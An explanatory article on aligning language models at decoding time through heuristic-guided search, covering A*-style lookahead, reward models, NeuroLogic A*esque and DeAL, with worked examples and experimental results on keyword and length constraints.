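# Heuristic-Guided Search for Aligning Language Models During Decoding

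## Text generation as a search problem

Heuristic-guided search is a way of controlling what a language model writes without changing the model. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. It writes by adding one piece at a time, so every answer is one path among very many possible paths. A search procedure can compare some of those paths as the text grows and favour the ones that meet an extra objective, such as containing certain words, staying under a certain length or avoiding dangerous advice. Researchers call the wider practice inference-time alignment or decoding-time alignment. "Alignment" here means that the text conforms to what the model's users, or the people responsible for it, want.

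The small pieces are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The prompt together with the tokens generated so far forms the prefix. For each prefix the model computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole text:

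$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The model produces only these probabilities, and decoding turns them into text. The methods below change only the decoding step. The model they steer is called the base model, and its weights (learned numerical parameters) stay fixed.

*DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) describes decoding in the standard terms of a search problem. A state is a sequence of tokens, and the start state is the prompt. An action chooses one token from the vocabulary, and the transition appends it to the sequence, always with the same result. A goal state is any sequence that ends with the end-of-text token. The paper also splits the reward into a task reward (is this a good summary of the article?) and an alignment reward (is it ten words or fewer?). The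 search space is a tree with the prompt at the root, one branch per vocabulary token at each fork, and a finished text at the end of each complete path.

### Four ordinary ways to decode

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never reconsiders. It is common and takes little compute, but it can miss the most probable text even in a small search tree. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The best second token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

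| First token | Probability | Best second token | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30. The better text starts with B, but the first step's probabilities don't show this.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. In this tree it produces the 0.36 text about 36 times in 100. Most implementations reshape the distribution before drawing. They can divide the logits by a constant called the temperature, which concentrates the probability on the leading tokens when it is below 1 and spreads it out when it is above 1. A temperature close to 0 reproduces greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Both methods guard against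 a weakness of plain sampling, which is that very unlikely tokens turn up too often and make the text incoherent. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, attributes this weakness to model error.

At each step, beam search extends every prefix it has kept by every token in the vocabulary, then keeps only the k most probable results. This is greedy decoding when k = 1, but with k = 2 it would carry both A and B into the second step of the example and find the 0.36 text. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) describes it as a pruned breadth-first search, which works through the tree level by level but keeps only a fixed number of prefixes at each level. Because of this pruning, beam search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text, since a prefix discarded early could have led to it.

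Some pruning is unavoidable because, in the worst case, the number of sequences an exact search must handle grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. Huang and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at about 30,000 tokens, which gives 900 million possible two-token texts and roughly $3.5\times10^{89}$ texts of twenty tokens.

Searching more thoroughly for the most probable text can make the output worse. In their survey, Welleck and colleagues report that very wide beams in beam search made machine translations worse, and that when researchers found the single most probable translation, it was often the empty text. Short outputs are favoured because every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than one. The survey also gives a more general example. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred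 flips is all heads, yet almost no real sequence looks like that. Probability under the base model is therefore a useful guide to fluent text but a doubtful thing to maximise. This is a large part of the case for adding a scorer, a separate function that rates a text against the user's actual objective.

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which generates N complete answers, rates each one, and keeps the highest-rated. In the two-token tree, four independent samples would include the text with probability 0.36 about 83 per cent of the time, and a scorer that rated it highest would then select it. Best-of-N needs only finished texts from the base model, so it works even through an interface that hides the probabilities. However, the scorer is applied only after the answers are complete, so if none of them is good, the procedure can only return the least bad. *Gradient-Guided Reward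 Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this dependence on the base model's candidates a fundamental limitation of sampling-based alignment methods.

Searching token by token allows the scorer to be used sooner, which makes the search problem easier but doesn't remove it. One run of the base model on a prefix gives the probabilities of all 30,000 possible next tokens, whereas an outside scorer usually has to rate each extension separately. Huang and colleagues therefore use the base model to select a short list of candidates at each step and score only those, so a token that the base model ranks too low is never scored.

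### Estimating what lies ahead: A* search

The trouble in the A-and-B example is that the score so far contains no information about the rest of the path. Route planning has the same trouble, and the classic remedy comes from there. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, proposed ranking each partial path by a sum:

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

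For a point $n$ on the map, $g(n)$ is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to $n$, and the heuristic $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Their algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), keeps a list of open points, repeatedly takes the one with the smallest $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, and adds its neighbours to the list. It stops when the point it takes is a goal. Their example is a network of cities joined by roads, with the straight-line distance to the destination as $h$. No road can be shorter than the straight line, so this estimate may be too low but never too high.

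An estimate with that property is admissible, which guarantees that A* finds the path with the lowest cost. To see why, suppose A* were about to stop at the destination by a route that costs more than the optimal one. Some point on the optimal route must still be open. Its $g$ is correct and its $h$ is not too high, so its $f$ is at most the cost of the optimal route, and hence smaller than the $f$ of the higher-cost route. A* would have taken that point first. An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives the search no guidance, so the search generally visits more points.

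Text generation reverses the sign of the search objective because a decoder looks for the highest score rather than the lowest cost. Meister and colleagues state that an admissible heuristic never overestimates future cost or, equivalently, never underestimates future reward, so it has to be optimistic. Decoders also use log probabilities, which turn the product of probabilities along a path into a sum that fits the A* formula.

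The small tree shows what the condition does. With the most optimistic estimate, that every continuation has probability 1, A* extends A first (0.6) and finds a finished text with probability 0.30. B is still open at 0.4, so A* extends it too and finds a text with probability 0.36. Nothing still open can beat that, so A* returns it. Suppose instead that the estimate for A is correct but the estimate for B is pessimistic, putting the probability of its best continuation at 0.5 when it is really 0.9. B's priority drops to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and A* returns the 0.30 text without extending B.

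When texts are scored by probability alone, the optimistic estimate is always available, since adding a token can only lower a text's probability or leave it unchanged. Meister and colleagues used this property to speed up beam search by about ten times on machine translation with a beam of 500, with identical results. Ratings of harmlessness or helpfulness lack this property. A warning in the last sentence can raise an answer's rating and a dangerous instruction can lower it, so a partial text's rating is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the final one. Even with an admissible heuristic, A* may have to explore the whole tree in the worst case.

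Work on language models has mostly adopted A*'s sum of the score so far and an estimate of the future score, without its guarantee of finding the best text. *NEUROLOGIC A*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) expands and prunes prefixes as beam search does, but adds an A*-like estimate of the future. Huang and colleagues describe their system as A* search, although it also prunes heavily and its estimates are not proven to be optimistic. In this literature, "heuristic" means a useful guess about where a prefix leads.

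### Scoring text that is not finished

Some scorers are a few lines of ordinary code, such as a word count or a check for required keywords. Nobody can write such a check for helpfulness, so researchers train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to predict human preference. The training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the one that people preferred. A standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as a function of the difference between their ratings:

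$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal ratings correspond to an even chance, and a one-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 73 per cent. Only differences between ratings matter here, so a rating of 2.0 means little by itself.

The people who labelled those pairs read complete answers, but a search has to choose among prefixes. Every system described from here on has this mismatch. Huang and colleagues give the example of judging whether a response is harmless and at most ten words long, which nobody can do after only four words. A few objectives allow early judgement. If the output must match a fixed pattern of characters, the decoder can reject a prefix at the first character that breaks the pattern, and if the limit is ten words, it can reject a text at the eleventh. But a prefix that has broken no rule yet may still lead to a bad ending, and an opening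 that sounds alarming may belong to a careful refusal.

One response is lookahead, in which the decoder generates a trial continuation from each candidate and the scorer rates the longer text. This text is closer to what the scorer was built to rate, but the decoder has to generate many tokens that it then discards. The rating also depends on which continuation is generated. A single greedy continuation may be neither the best nor the most typical of those that could follow the candidate.

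A value function is a trained model that avoids the need for trial text by predicting, from the prefix alone, the score the finished text will receive. It is easily confused with a reward model because both take in text and return one number. A reward model scores the answer it is given, whereas a value function predicts the average score of the finished answers if generation continues from the prefix. That average depends on how the text is continued. A value function trained on the base model's own continuations predicts the score if steering stops at the current token, so a decoder that keeps steering may do better than predicted.

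One can also apply a reward model trained on complete answers directly to unfinished text. The ratings are then reliable only if the model generalizes to input unlike its training data.

### Steering the output or changing the weights

The usual way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the weights. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe its three stages. Developers first train the model on good examples of instructions and responses. They then train a reward model on preference data. In the last stage they adjust the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher ratings, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

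$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the new model, $p$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. This penalty protects the quality of the language and limits over-optimisation, in which ratings rise while the quality they should measure falls.

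This objective has an exact solution:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal model takes each text's original probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows with its rating, and rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the total is one. With $\beta=1$, a one-point lead in rating multiplies a text's odds against a rival by about 2.7. Nothing in the formula requires retraining. RLHF tries to build $q$ into the weights, while a decoder can try to produce text from $q$ with the weights as they are. To do so exactly, one token at a time, it would need

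$$q(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over every way the base model might finish the text after $y_t$. This is the problem of unfinished text again, now as a sum over more continuations than any computer can list. Chittepu and colleagues make the point about token-level methods in general: the exact next-token distribution is intractable, and each method puts some approximation in its place.

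Huang and colleagues justify approximating an objective at every token, rather than training the model once, mainly by pointing to users' needs. Alignment objectives change over time and differ between groups, so a model trained to one developer's principles may suit another group badly. A user's objective may also be private, such as a reward model trained on confidential data that the user will not share with the developer, or it may not exist yet when the developer trains the model. Chittepu and colleagues add that retraining is expensive, because an organisation may have to repeat it for each application and user population, and whenever safety requirements change. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) notes that the weights may also be frozen or inaccessible.

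That last reason is weaker than it looks, because any method that adjusts next-token probabilities needs access to them, and Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold them, partly for security. A customer who cannot retrain a hosted model often cannot steer it token by token either, and can only use best-of-N. The reasons about private and changing objectives are stronger, but they apply most directly to people who run the base model themselves or whose provider offers steering as a service.

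Search during decoding comes fairly close to retraining in quality where researchers have compared them. Welleck and colleagues cite an experiment in which best-of-N with 1,024 answers per prompt was competitive with an RLHF-trained model that used ordinary decoding. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, best-of-N did better than the other decoding-time methods and approached the performance of retrained models. The two approaches can also be combined, since a decoder can steer a model that has already gone through RLHF. Retraining requires a large amount of computation in advance, while search adds computation to every answer.

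## Looking ahead for required words with NeuroLogic A*esque

Lu and colleagues introduced lookahead to this line of research in December 2021 with NeuroLogic A*esque. Their scorer checks only whether a text contains every word the user requires and none the user forbids. This check makes no errors, so a missing required word is a failure of the search.

The experiments use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and translation models from the same period. With a current model, most people would first try asking for the words in the prompt. Papay and Klinger (2026) observe in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* that this often works if the model understands language well, the instructions are easy and the user can accept an occasional failure. The numbers below therefore measure what lookahead adds to a weak model and may overstate what it would add to a strong one.

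### Writing word requirements as logic

NeuroLogic A*esque extends an earlier decoder called NeuroLogic, which Lu, West and colleagues (2020) presented in *NeuroLogic Decoding*. Its smallest unit is a literal, a statement that a certain word or phrase appears in the text, or that it doesn't. Literals joined by "or" form a clause, and the finished text should satisfy every clause. A recipe might have these three:

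$$(\text{steak}\lor\text{beef})\;\land\;(\text{garlic})\;\land\;(\lnot\,\text{pork})$$

The recipe must mention steak or beef, mention garlic, and never mention pork. A user can also use "or" to accept any form of a word, such as "drive", "drives" or "drove".

As the text grows, the decoder tracks which clauses are settled and which could still change:

| Clause | Text so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
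| garlic | no garlic yet | unsatisfied, but a later token can fix it |
| garlic | mentions garlic | satisfied for good |
| not pork | no pork yet | satisfied, but a later token can break it |
| not pork | mentions pork | unsatisfied for good |

Only the case in the last row justifies discarding a prefix immediately. Forbidding a word is therefore much easier than requiring one, because the decoder can reject the forbidden token as soon as it appears. One of the 2020 experiments used both kinds of constraint to reduce gender bias in translation. For each person in an English sentence, the decoder required the German word with the correct gender and forbade the other form. The share of people translated with the correct gender rose from 60.5 to 91.0 per cent.

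For required phrases, NeuroLogic gives partial credit:

$$f(y_{\le t})=\log p(y_{\le t}\mid x)+\lambda_1\max_{a}\frac{|\hat a|}{|a|}$$

Here $a$ is a phrase the text still lacks, $\hat a$ is the part of it already written, and $\lambda_1$ is the weight of the credit. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text so far is "The boy climbs an apple", the fraction is one half. The credit starts only once the first token of the phrase has been written, so the formula does not help choose the words that lead up to the phrase.

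### Estimating whether a missing word will fit

Lu and colleagues add a term for that earlier stage. The decoder generates $\ell$ trial tokens after a candidate and computes

$$h=\lambda_2\,\max_{a}\;\max_{t\le t'\le t+\ell}\;\log p\big(a\text{ begins at position }t'\mid x,\,y_{<t'}\big)$$

At each position in the trial text, the base model has already assigned a probability to every possible next token, including the missing word. The decoder takes the missing word's highest probability across these positions. The word doesn't have to appear in the trial text, as long as it was likely at some position. If the missing item is a phrase of several tokens, the decoder uses the probability of the whole phrase.

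The outer maximum runs over the phrases still missing, so only the most likely one affects the score. A prefix that makes one missing phrase likely but rules out the other three can therefore score as high as one that keeps all four possible.

In the paper's example, the model must write a sentence with the concepts "car", "drive" and "snow". The text so far is "I drive my car during the", so only "snow" is still missing. GPT-2 gives "summer" a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2, so beam search ranks "summer" first. The table below completes the calculation with $\lambda_2=0.25$, the weight used for the fine-tuned GPT-2. The probabilities for "snow" are invented for illustration.

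| Next token | Probability | Log probability | Best probability of "snow" | Estimate $h$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.001 | −1.73 | −2.64 |
| winter | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −1.91 |

"Winter" now ranks first. Because the weight is only a quarter, the estimate overturns a two-to-one preference for "summer" only if "snow" is more than 16 times as probable after "winter" as after "summer".

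### One step of the search

1. The decoder extends each prefix in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. A beam of 20 and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 600,000 candidates.
2. It generates a lookahead from a candidate and computes the estimate $h$.
3. It adds $h$ to the candidate's log probability and any partial credit.
4. It prunes candidates that have broken a clause for good, and those that rank too low either in probability or in the number of clauses satisfied.
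5. It groups the survivors by which clauses they have satisfied for good.
6. It takes the best candidate from each group in rotation until the beam is full.

The tests in step 4 don't use the estimate, so a program can run them first and avoid generating lookaheads for the hundreds of thousands of candidates that fail.

Grouping addresses a weakness of grid beam search, an older method that compares all prefixes containing the same number of required words. Papay and Klinger show that prefixes with common words rank higher early on, so the rare words are left until the end of the sentence, where they may fit badly. NeuroLogic puts prefixes that contain a rare required word in a different group from those that contain a common one, and selects from each group in turn.

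When the search ends, the decoder returns the highest-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses. That text may still lack a required word.

### Kinds of lookahead

Lu and colleagues compare four ways of generating the trial text, including greedy, beam and sampled lookahead. Greedy lookahead produces a single continuation by greedy decoding. Beam lookahead runs a small beam search and returns several probable continuations, while sampled lookahead draws several at random. When there are several continuations, the decoder uses the highest estimate among them.

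Soft lookahead also follows a single path, but it doesn't commit to one token at each step. Instead, it feeds the model an average of all tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as input. The average is weighted by the tokens' probabilities after a temperature adjustment. At a temperature near zero, this is the same as greedy lookahead, and at a very high temperature, all tokens in the vocabulary are weighted equally.

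The choice of lookahead method made little difference. On CommonGen, a test that asks for a sentence containing a few given concepts, human raters gave a fine-tuned GPT-2 average scores of 2.59 with greedy lookahead, 2.58 with sampled and 2.60 with beam, on a three-point scale. Soft lookahead did only slightly better than greedy when its temperature was carefully tuned. Greedy lookahead is the fastest, so it is the sensible default.

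The length of the lookahead mattered more. With greedy lookahead on CommonGen, results improved up to a horizon of about 5 to 7 tokens and then declined. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of predicting far ahead. Each token in a trial text depends on the tokens before it, so one unlikely choice makes the rest a poor guide to what the decoder will write.

The best horizon varies by task. CommonGen sentences average about 13 words, so looking ahead 5 to 7 tokens covers a good part of one. For translation, the same tuning procedure selected a horizon of 35 tokens, with a much smaller weight on the estimate (0.05). The source sentence largely determines what a translation will contain, which may keep long trial texts close to the final output, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

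### What lookahead added

The table compares NeuroLogic with NeuroLogic A*esque, which uses greedy lookahead throughout. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with human-written sentences. Coverage is the percentage of required items that appear in the output.

| Task | BLEU | Coverage | Human rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, no fine-tuning | 24.7 → 28.6 | 96.7 → 97.1 | 2.50 → 2.70 |
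| CommonGen, fine-tuned | 26.7 → 28.2 | 97.7 → 97.8 | 2.50 → 2.59 |
| Questions from keywords | 11.2 → 14.7 | 90.6 → 100.0 | 2.51 → 2.76 |
| Sentences from data tables | 47.6 → 49.2 | 97.6 → 100.0 | not reported |
| English–German translation | 26.5 → 26.7 | 95.1 → 95.8 | not reported |

On CommonGen, lookahead barely changed coverage because NeuroLogic already included nearly all the required words, but it improved the quality of the sentences. Given "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", NeuroLogic produced "Piece of wood used for cutting", while the version with lookahead produced "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." Raters also scored GPT-2 with lookahead and no fine-tuning (2.70) above every fine-tuned version (at most 2.60). These ratings cover 100 examples with three raters each, whose agreement was only fair to moderate, so a difference as small as 2.50 against 2.59 is weak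 evidence.

Lookahead improved constraint satisfaction most clearly in question generation. The output had to contain all the keywords, start with a question word and have an auxiliary verb such as "is" in second or third place. Given "controversial", "aspect" and "imperialism", NeuroLogic produced "Whose imperialism is it, anyway?", which leaves out "controversial" and "aspect". With lookahead, it produced "What is the most controversial aspect of imperialism?" The opening words of a question restrict what can follow, so an early choice can make a later keyword hard to place. The test had 300 keyword sets and no training data, and Lu and colleagues reused their CommonGen settings.

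The overall gain in translation was small. It was larger for sentences with two or more required terms, where coverage rose from 93.7 to 96.5 per cent, but with only 36 such sentences, this is a difference of two or three terms.

The table-to-text results suggest that lookahead helps less as the base model improves. Lookahead added 1.6 BLEU points to NeuroLogic's score when GPT-2 was trained on 0.1 per cent of the training data (about five examples), but 0.5 points when it was trained on 5 per cent.

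All of this was expensive. The paper's appendix gives the time per sentence for the fine-tuned GPT-2 on CommonGen:

| Decoder | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.20 |
| NeuroLogic | 2.04 |
| NeuroLogic A*esque | 19.24 |

Lookahead made NeuroLogic more than nine times slower, or about 96 times slower than plain beam search. The abstract nevertheless describes the lookahead heuristics as efficient for large models. Decoding was so slow that Lu and colleagues tried only the greedy version on CommonGen without fine-tuning. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024) set out to reduce the time lookahead takes.

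### Why it is "A*esque" and not A*

A*'s optimality guarantee depends on being able to return to any path it has left open. On CommonGen, NeuroLogic A*esque keeps 20 prefixes at each step and deletes the rest. If a required word would fit naturally nine tokens after a prefix, a five-token lookahead may give the prefix no credit for that word, and the decoder can't recover the prefix once it has left the beam.

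The estimate isn't admissible either, because it can be too low. A greedy lookahead follows only one path, which may never come close to generating "snow" even when a slightly less probable path does.

An optimistic estimate wouldn't restore the guarantee, because pruning alone removes it. An exact method isn't practical either, because choosing each token by the best possible future is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems efficiently in every case. The case for this kind of lookahead therefore rests on experiments.

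### Other ways to estimate the missing words

Papay and Klinger's decoder adds up the rarity of each missing word and subtracts the total from the prefix's log probability, without generating any trial text. This takes almost no compute and counts every missing word, whereas the A*esque estimate counts only the most promising one. But the penalty ignores context. After both "summer" and "winter", the only missing word is "snow", so both get the same penalty and "summer" still scores higher.

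Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, remove the short horizon instead. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the base model. It is simple enough that a program can calculate exactly, under that model, the probability that the rest of the text will satisfy all the clauses. For a GPT-2 that hasn't learned the task, the decoder multiplies each next-token probability by this number:

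$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\text{constraints})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;P_{\text{HMM}}(\text{constraints}\mid y_{\le t})$$

A token that makes the constraints impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero, so every finished text satisfies them. NeuroLogic A*esque has no such guarantee, even though it reached 100 per cent on two tasks. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method produces better text on CommonGen than earlier constrained decoders. But the guarantee covers only the presence of the words, and the calculation runs through every subset of the clauses, which is 16 subsets for four required words and more than a million for twenty.

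These methods all depend on a requirement that can be written as a logical statement about words. A blocklist, for example, can't catch a dangerous instruction written in harmless words. DeAL keeps the lookahead but replaces the word check with whatever scorer the user supplies.

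## Plugging in any alignment objective with DeAL

DeAL (Decoding-time Alignment) accepts any scorer that turns text into a number, such as a word count, a reward model or a weighted mix of several scorers. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, released the paper in February 2024 and published it with a revised abstract in July 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In the 2024 abstract, they acknowledged that DeAL's generality makes decoding slower. In the 2025 abstract, they left this out and described DeAL as "largely complementary" to existing alignment methods. The experiments and numbers below come from the 2024 version.

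### The task, the alignment objective and the prompt

DeAL divides the reward into a task part, $R_t$, and an alignment part, $R_a$, but its scorer measures only $R_a$. The search doesn't check whether a summary is accurate or an answer is on topic, so DeAL relies on the base model's probabilities for that.

How the two rewards relate depends on the task. They coincide when the task is to write a sentence with given keywords. They are separate when the task is to summarise an article in ten words, since a summary can be accurate but too long, or short but wrong. The relationship is more complicated for chatbot answers that should be both helpful and harmless, because the most helpful answer is safe for some questions and dangerous for others.

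The search starts from the prompt, which Huang and colleagues split into a task instruction, an alignment instruction and the task input. In a summarisation task, for example, the task instruction is to summarise the article, the alignment instruction is to use one sentence of no more than ten words, and the input is the article.

The alignment instruction affects the search because it changes the base model's token probabilities. A request for brevity, for example, makes short openings more probable, so the search has less work to do. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the instruction as a setting to tune, although they chose theirs by hand after trying a few. A user can also leave it empty, such as when the objective is private or hard to put into words.

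### How DeAL chooses a token

At each step the decoder takes the $k$ most probable next tokens from the base model. It extends each of them with a greedy lookahead of up to $l$ tokens, has the scorer rate the result, and computes

$$c(y_t)=\log P(y_{1:t}\mid p)+\lambda\,h(y_{1:t+l},p)$$

The first term is the log probability of the text up to and including the candidate, given the prompt $p$. In the second term, $h$ is the scorer's rating of that text together with its lookahead, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the user chooses. The decoder appends the candidate with the highest total, discards the lookaheads and moves to the next token. All candidates at a given step share earlier tokens, so their first terms differ only in the probability of the last token.

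Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The base model gives a probability of 0.7 to a token that begins an unsafe answer and 0.3 to one that begins a safe answer. The scorer rates the unsafe lookahead 0.1 and the safe one 0.9.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Total for unsafe opening | Total for safe opening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | −1.20 | unsafe |
| 1 | −0.26 | −0.30 | unsafe |
| 2 | −0.16 | 0.60 | safe |

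The safe opening wins once the weighted difference in ratings exceeds the difference in log probability:

$$\lambda>\frac{\log 0.7-\log 0.3}{0.9-0.1}=\frac{0.847}{0.8}\approx 1.06$$

This threshold depends on how far apart the scorer's ratings are. If it had rated the same two lookaheads 0.45 and 0.55, the weight would have to exceed 8.5. Reward models have no common scale, so a weight that works with one scorer may be far too small or too large for another. The paper's main text doesn't give the weights that Huang and colleagues used.

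With a pass-or-fail scorer, the weight $\lambda$ acts as a fixed bonus for passing. At $\lambda=3$, a candidate that passes beats a failing one that is up to 20 times more probable. If all candidates pass or all fail, DeAL picks the same token as greedy decoding.

The rule can also be compared with the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Setting $\lambda=1/\beta$ and taking the exponential of DeAL's total gives

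$$e^{c(y_t)}=P(y_{1:t}\mid p)\;e^{\,h(y_{1:t+l},p)/\beta}$$

DeAL rates an opening by one greedy continuation, whereas the exact solution averages over all continuations. DeAL also takes the top token every time, whereas the exact solution is a distribution to sample from. Rating only one continuation can make an opening look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the most probable continuation is a refusal, the opening gets a good rating even if 40 per cent of its continuations are dangerous. If the most probable continuation is dangerous, the opening gets a bad rating even if DeAL could have steered it somewhere safe a few tokens later.

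Although Huang and colleagues call this A*, their experiments keep a single prefix and greedily add the best of the $k$ candidates. They call $k$ the beam size, but it is only the number of next tokens that the decoder considers. With only one prefix, the decoder cannot go back if an early choice turns out badly, and can only pick the best way to continue from it. DeAL is therefore even further from A* than NeuroLogic A*esque, which kept 20 prefixes on CommonGen. The framework allows beam search or sampling for the final choice, but Huang and colleagues leave tests of these combinations to future work.

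### What can serve as a scorer

The simplest scorers are programs that check a rule, such as a required pattern of characters, a set of keywords or a word limit. For harmlessness and helpfulness, Huang and colleagues use reward models of the kind that developers train for RLHF. A user can also combine several scorers into one:

$$h=w_{\text{harmless}}R_{\text{harmless}}+w_{\text{helpful}}R_{\text{helpful}}$$

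Changing the weights changes the balance between the two objectives without any training. Huang and colleagues mention other ways to combine scorers, such as a piecewise function, which applies different formulas in different cases, or weights learned from data, but they test only the weighted sum.

The framework also covers two older methods. Adding safety instructions to the prompt is DeAL with an alignment instruction and no scorer. Generating several answers with beam search and then reranking them is DeAL with a scorer that acts only on finished texts. The experiments use both as baselines, so the comparison can show what scoring during generation adds.

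### Keywords

The keyword experiment uses CommonGen, with three to five keywords per sentence. The base models are Falcon-7B-instruct, MPT-7B-instruct and Dolly-v2-3B, all open models from 2023. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and the lookahead to 32 tokens, enough to complete a typical CommonGen sentence. The scorer checks whether all the keywords are present, in any grammatical form. The prompt always asks for the keywords, so the table compares prompting alone with prompting plus search.

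| Model | Sentences with all keywords | Average share of keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| MPT-7B-instruct | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Dolly-v2-3B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 0.65 → 0.79 |

When asked to use the keywords "cat", "couch" and "pet", Falcon left out "pet". With DeAL, it wrote about a cat "loved and cared for by the pet owner". All three models did worse as the number of keywords rose, but DeAL helped them regardless of how many keywords they were given.

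DeAL improved the weakest model the most and the strongest the least. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues state that DeAL works better with models that follow instructions better. That is true of the final result, which was best for MPT, but not of the improvement over prompting. On this task, DeAL would add very little to a current model that almost always includes the keywords when asked.

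Dolly still missed at least one keyword in about half of its sentences. Given "field", "look" and "stand", it first wrote "The field is beautiful today." DeAL changed this to "A field full of flowers looks beautiful", which still lacks "stand". The scorer probably contributes to such failures. A lookahead with two of the three keywords fails the check and gets the same rating as one with none, so the search doesn't favor it. To preserve this kind of progress, NeuroLogic gives partial credit for a half-written phrase and groups prefixes by the clauses they satisfy.

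Huang and colleagues compare DeAL only with prompting here, not with decoders built for keywords. Lu and colleagues reported that NeuroLogic A*esque included 97 per cent of required words with a GPT-2 not trained on the task. DeAL's best figure is 96 per cent, with a much larger model. The experiments' settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a general-purpose search beats a specialised one on this task. Huang and colleagues also report no ratings of the sentences' quality, where lookahead had helped most in the earlier work, explaining that the sentences contained no grammatical disfluencies.

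### Ten-word summaries

The task in the length experiment is to summarize articles in at most ten words. The articles come from XSUM, a dataset of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries. Huang and colleagues kept the 176 test articles whose human-written summary met the limit, to ensure that a good summary of that length was possible. They set $k$ to 5 and again used a lookahead of 32 tokens, which on this dataset covers about eleven words and the final punctuation.

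This experiment separates the effect of the prompt from that of the search. "Prompt" below means that the prompt states the ten-word limit and the model decodes normally. "DeAL" means that the scorer enforces the limit and the prompt doesn't mention it. People judged whether each summary was faithful to the article, and rated its relevance and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Within ten words | Faithful | Relevance | Coherence |
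|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4.21 | 4.72 |
| Falcon, DeAL | 0.44 | 0.48 | 4.15 | 4.45 |
| Falcon, prompt + DeAL | 0.73 | 0.72 | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| MPT, prompt | 0.03 | 0.86 | 4.66 | 4.93 |
| MPT, DeAL | 0.53 | 0.79 | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| MPT, prompt + DeAL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 4.31 | 4.97 |

When asked to keep to the limit, MPT did so in about five of the 176 summaries. DeAL raised this to about half. Counting words while writing is hard for a model of this kind, but a program can count them without error, so a scorer has a clear advantage over an instruction here.

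Without the length limit in the prompt, the share of Falcon's summaries that were faithful fell from 0.79 to 0.48. For an article about a wall hanging on the life of Rob Donn, a poet born in 1714, the prompt alone produced a correct summary of 26 words. DeAL alone produced "1714-died poet's work to be recreated in Strathnaver", which meets the limit but gives his birth year as the year he died. The two together produced "Wall hanging to celebrate Rob Donn's life and work."

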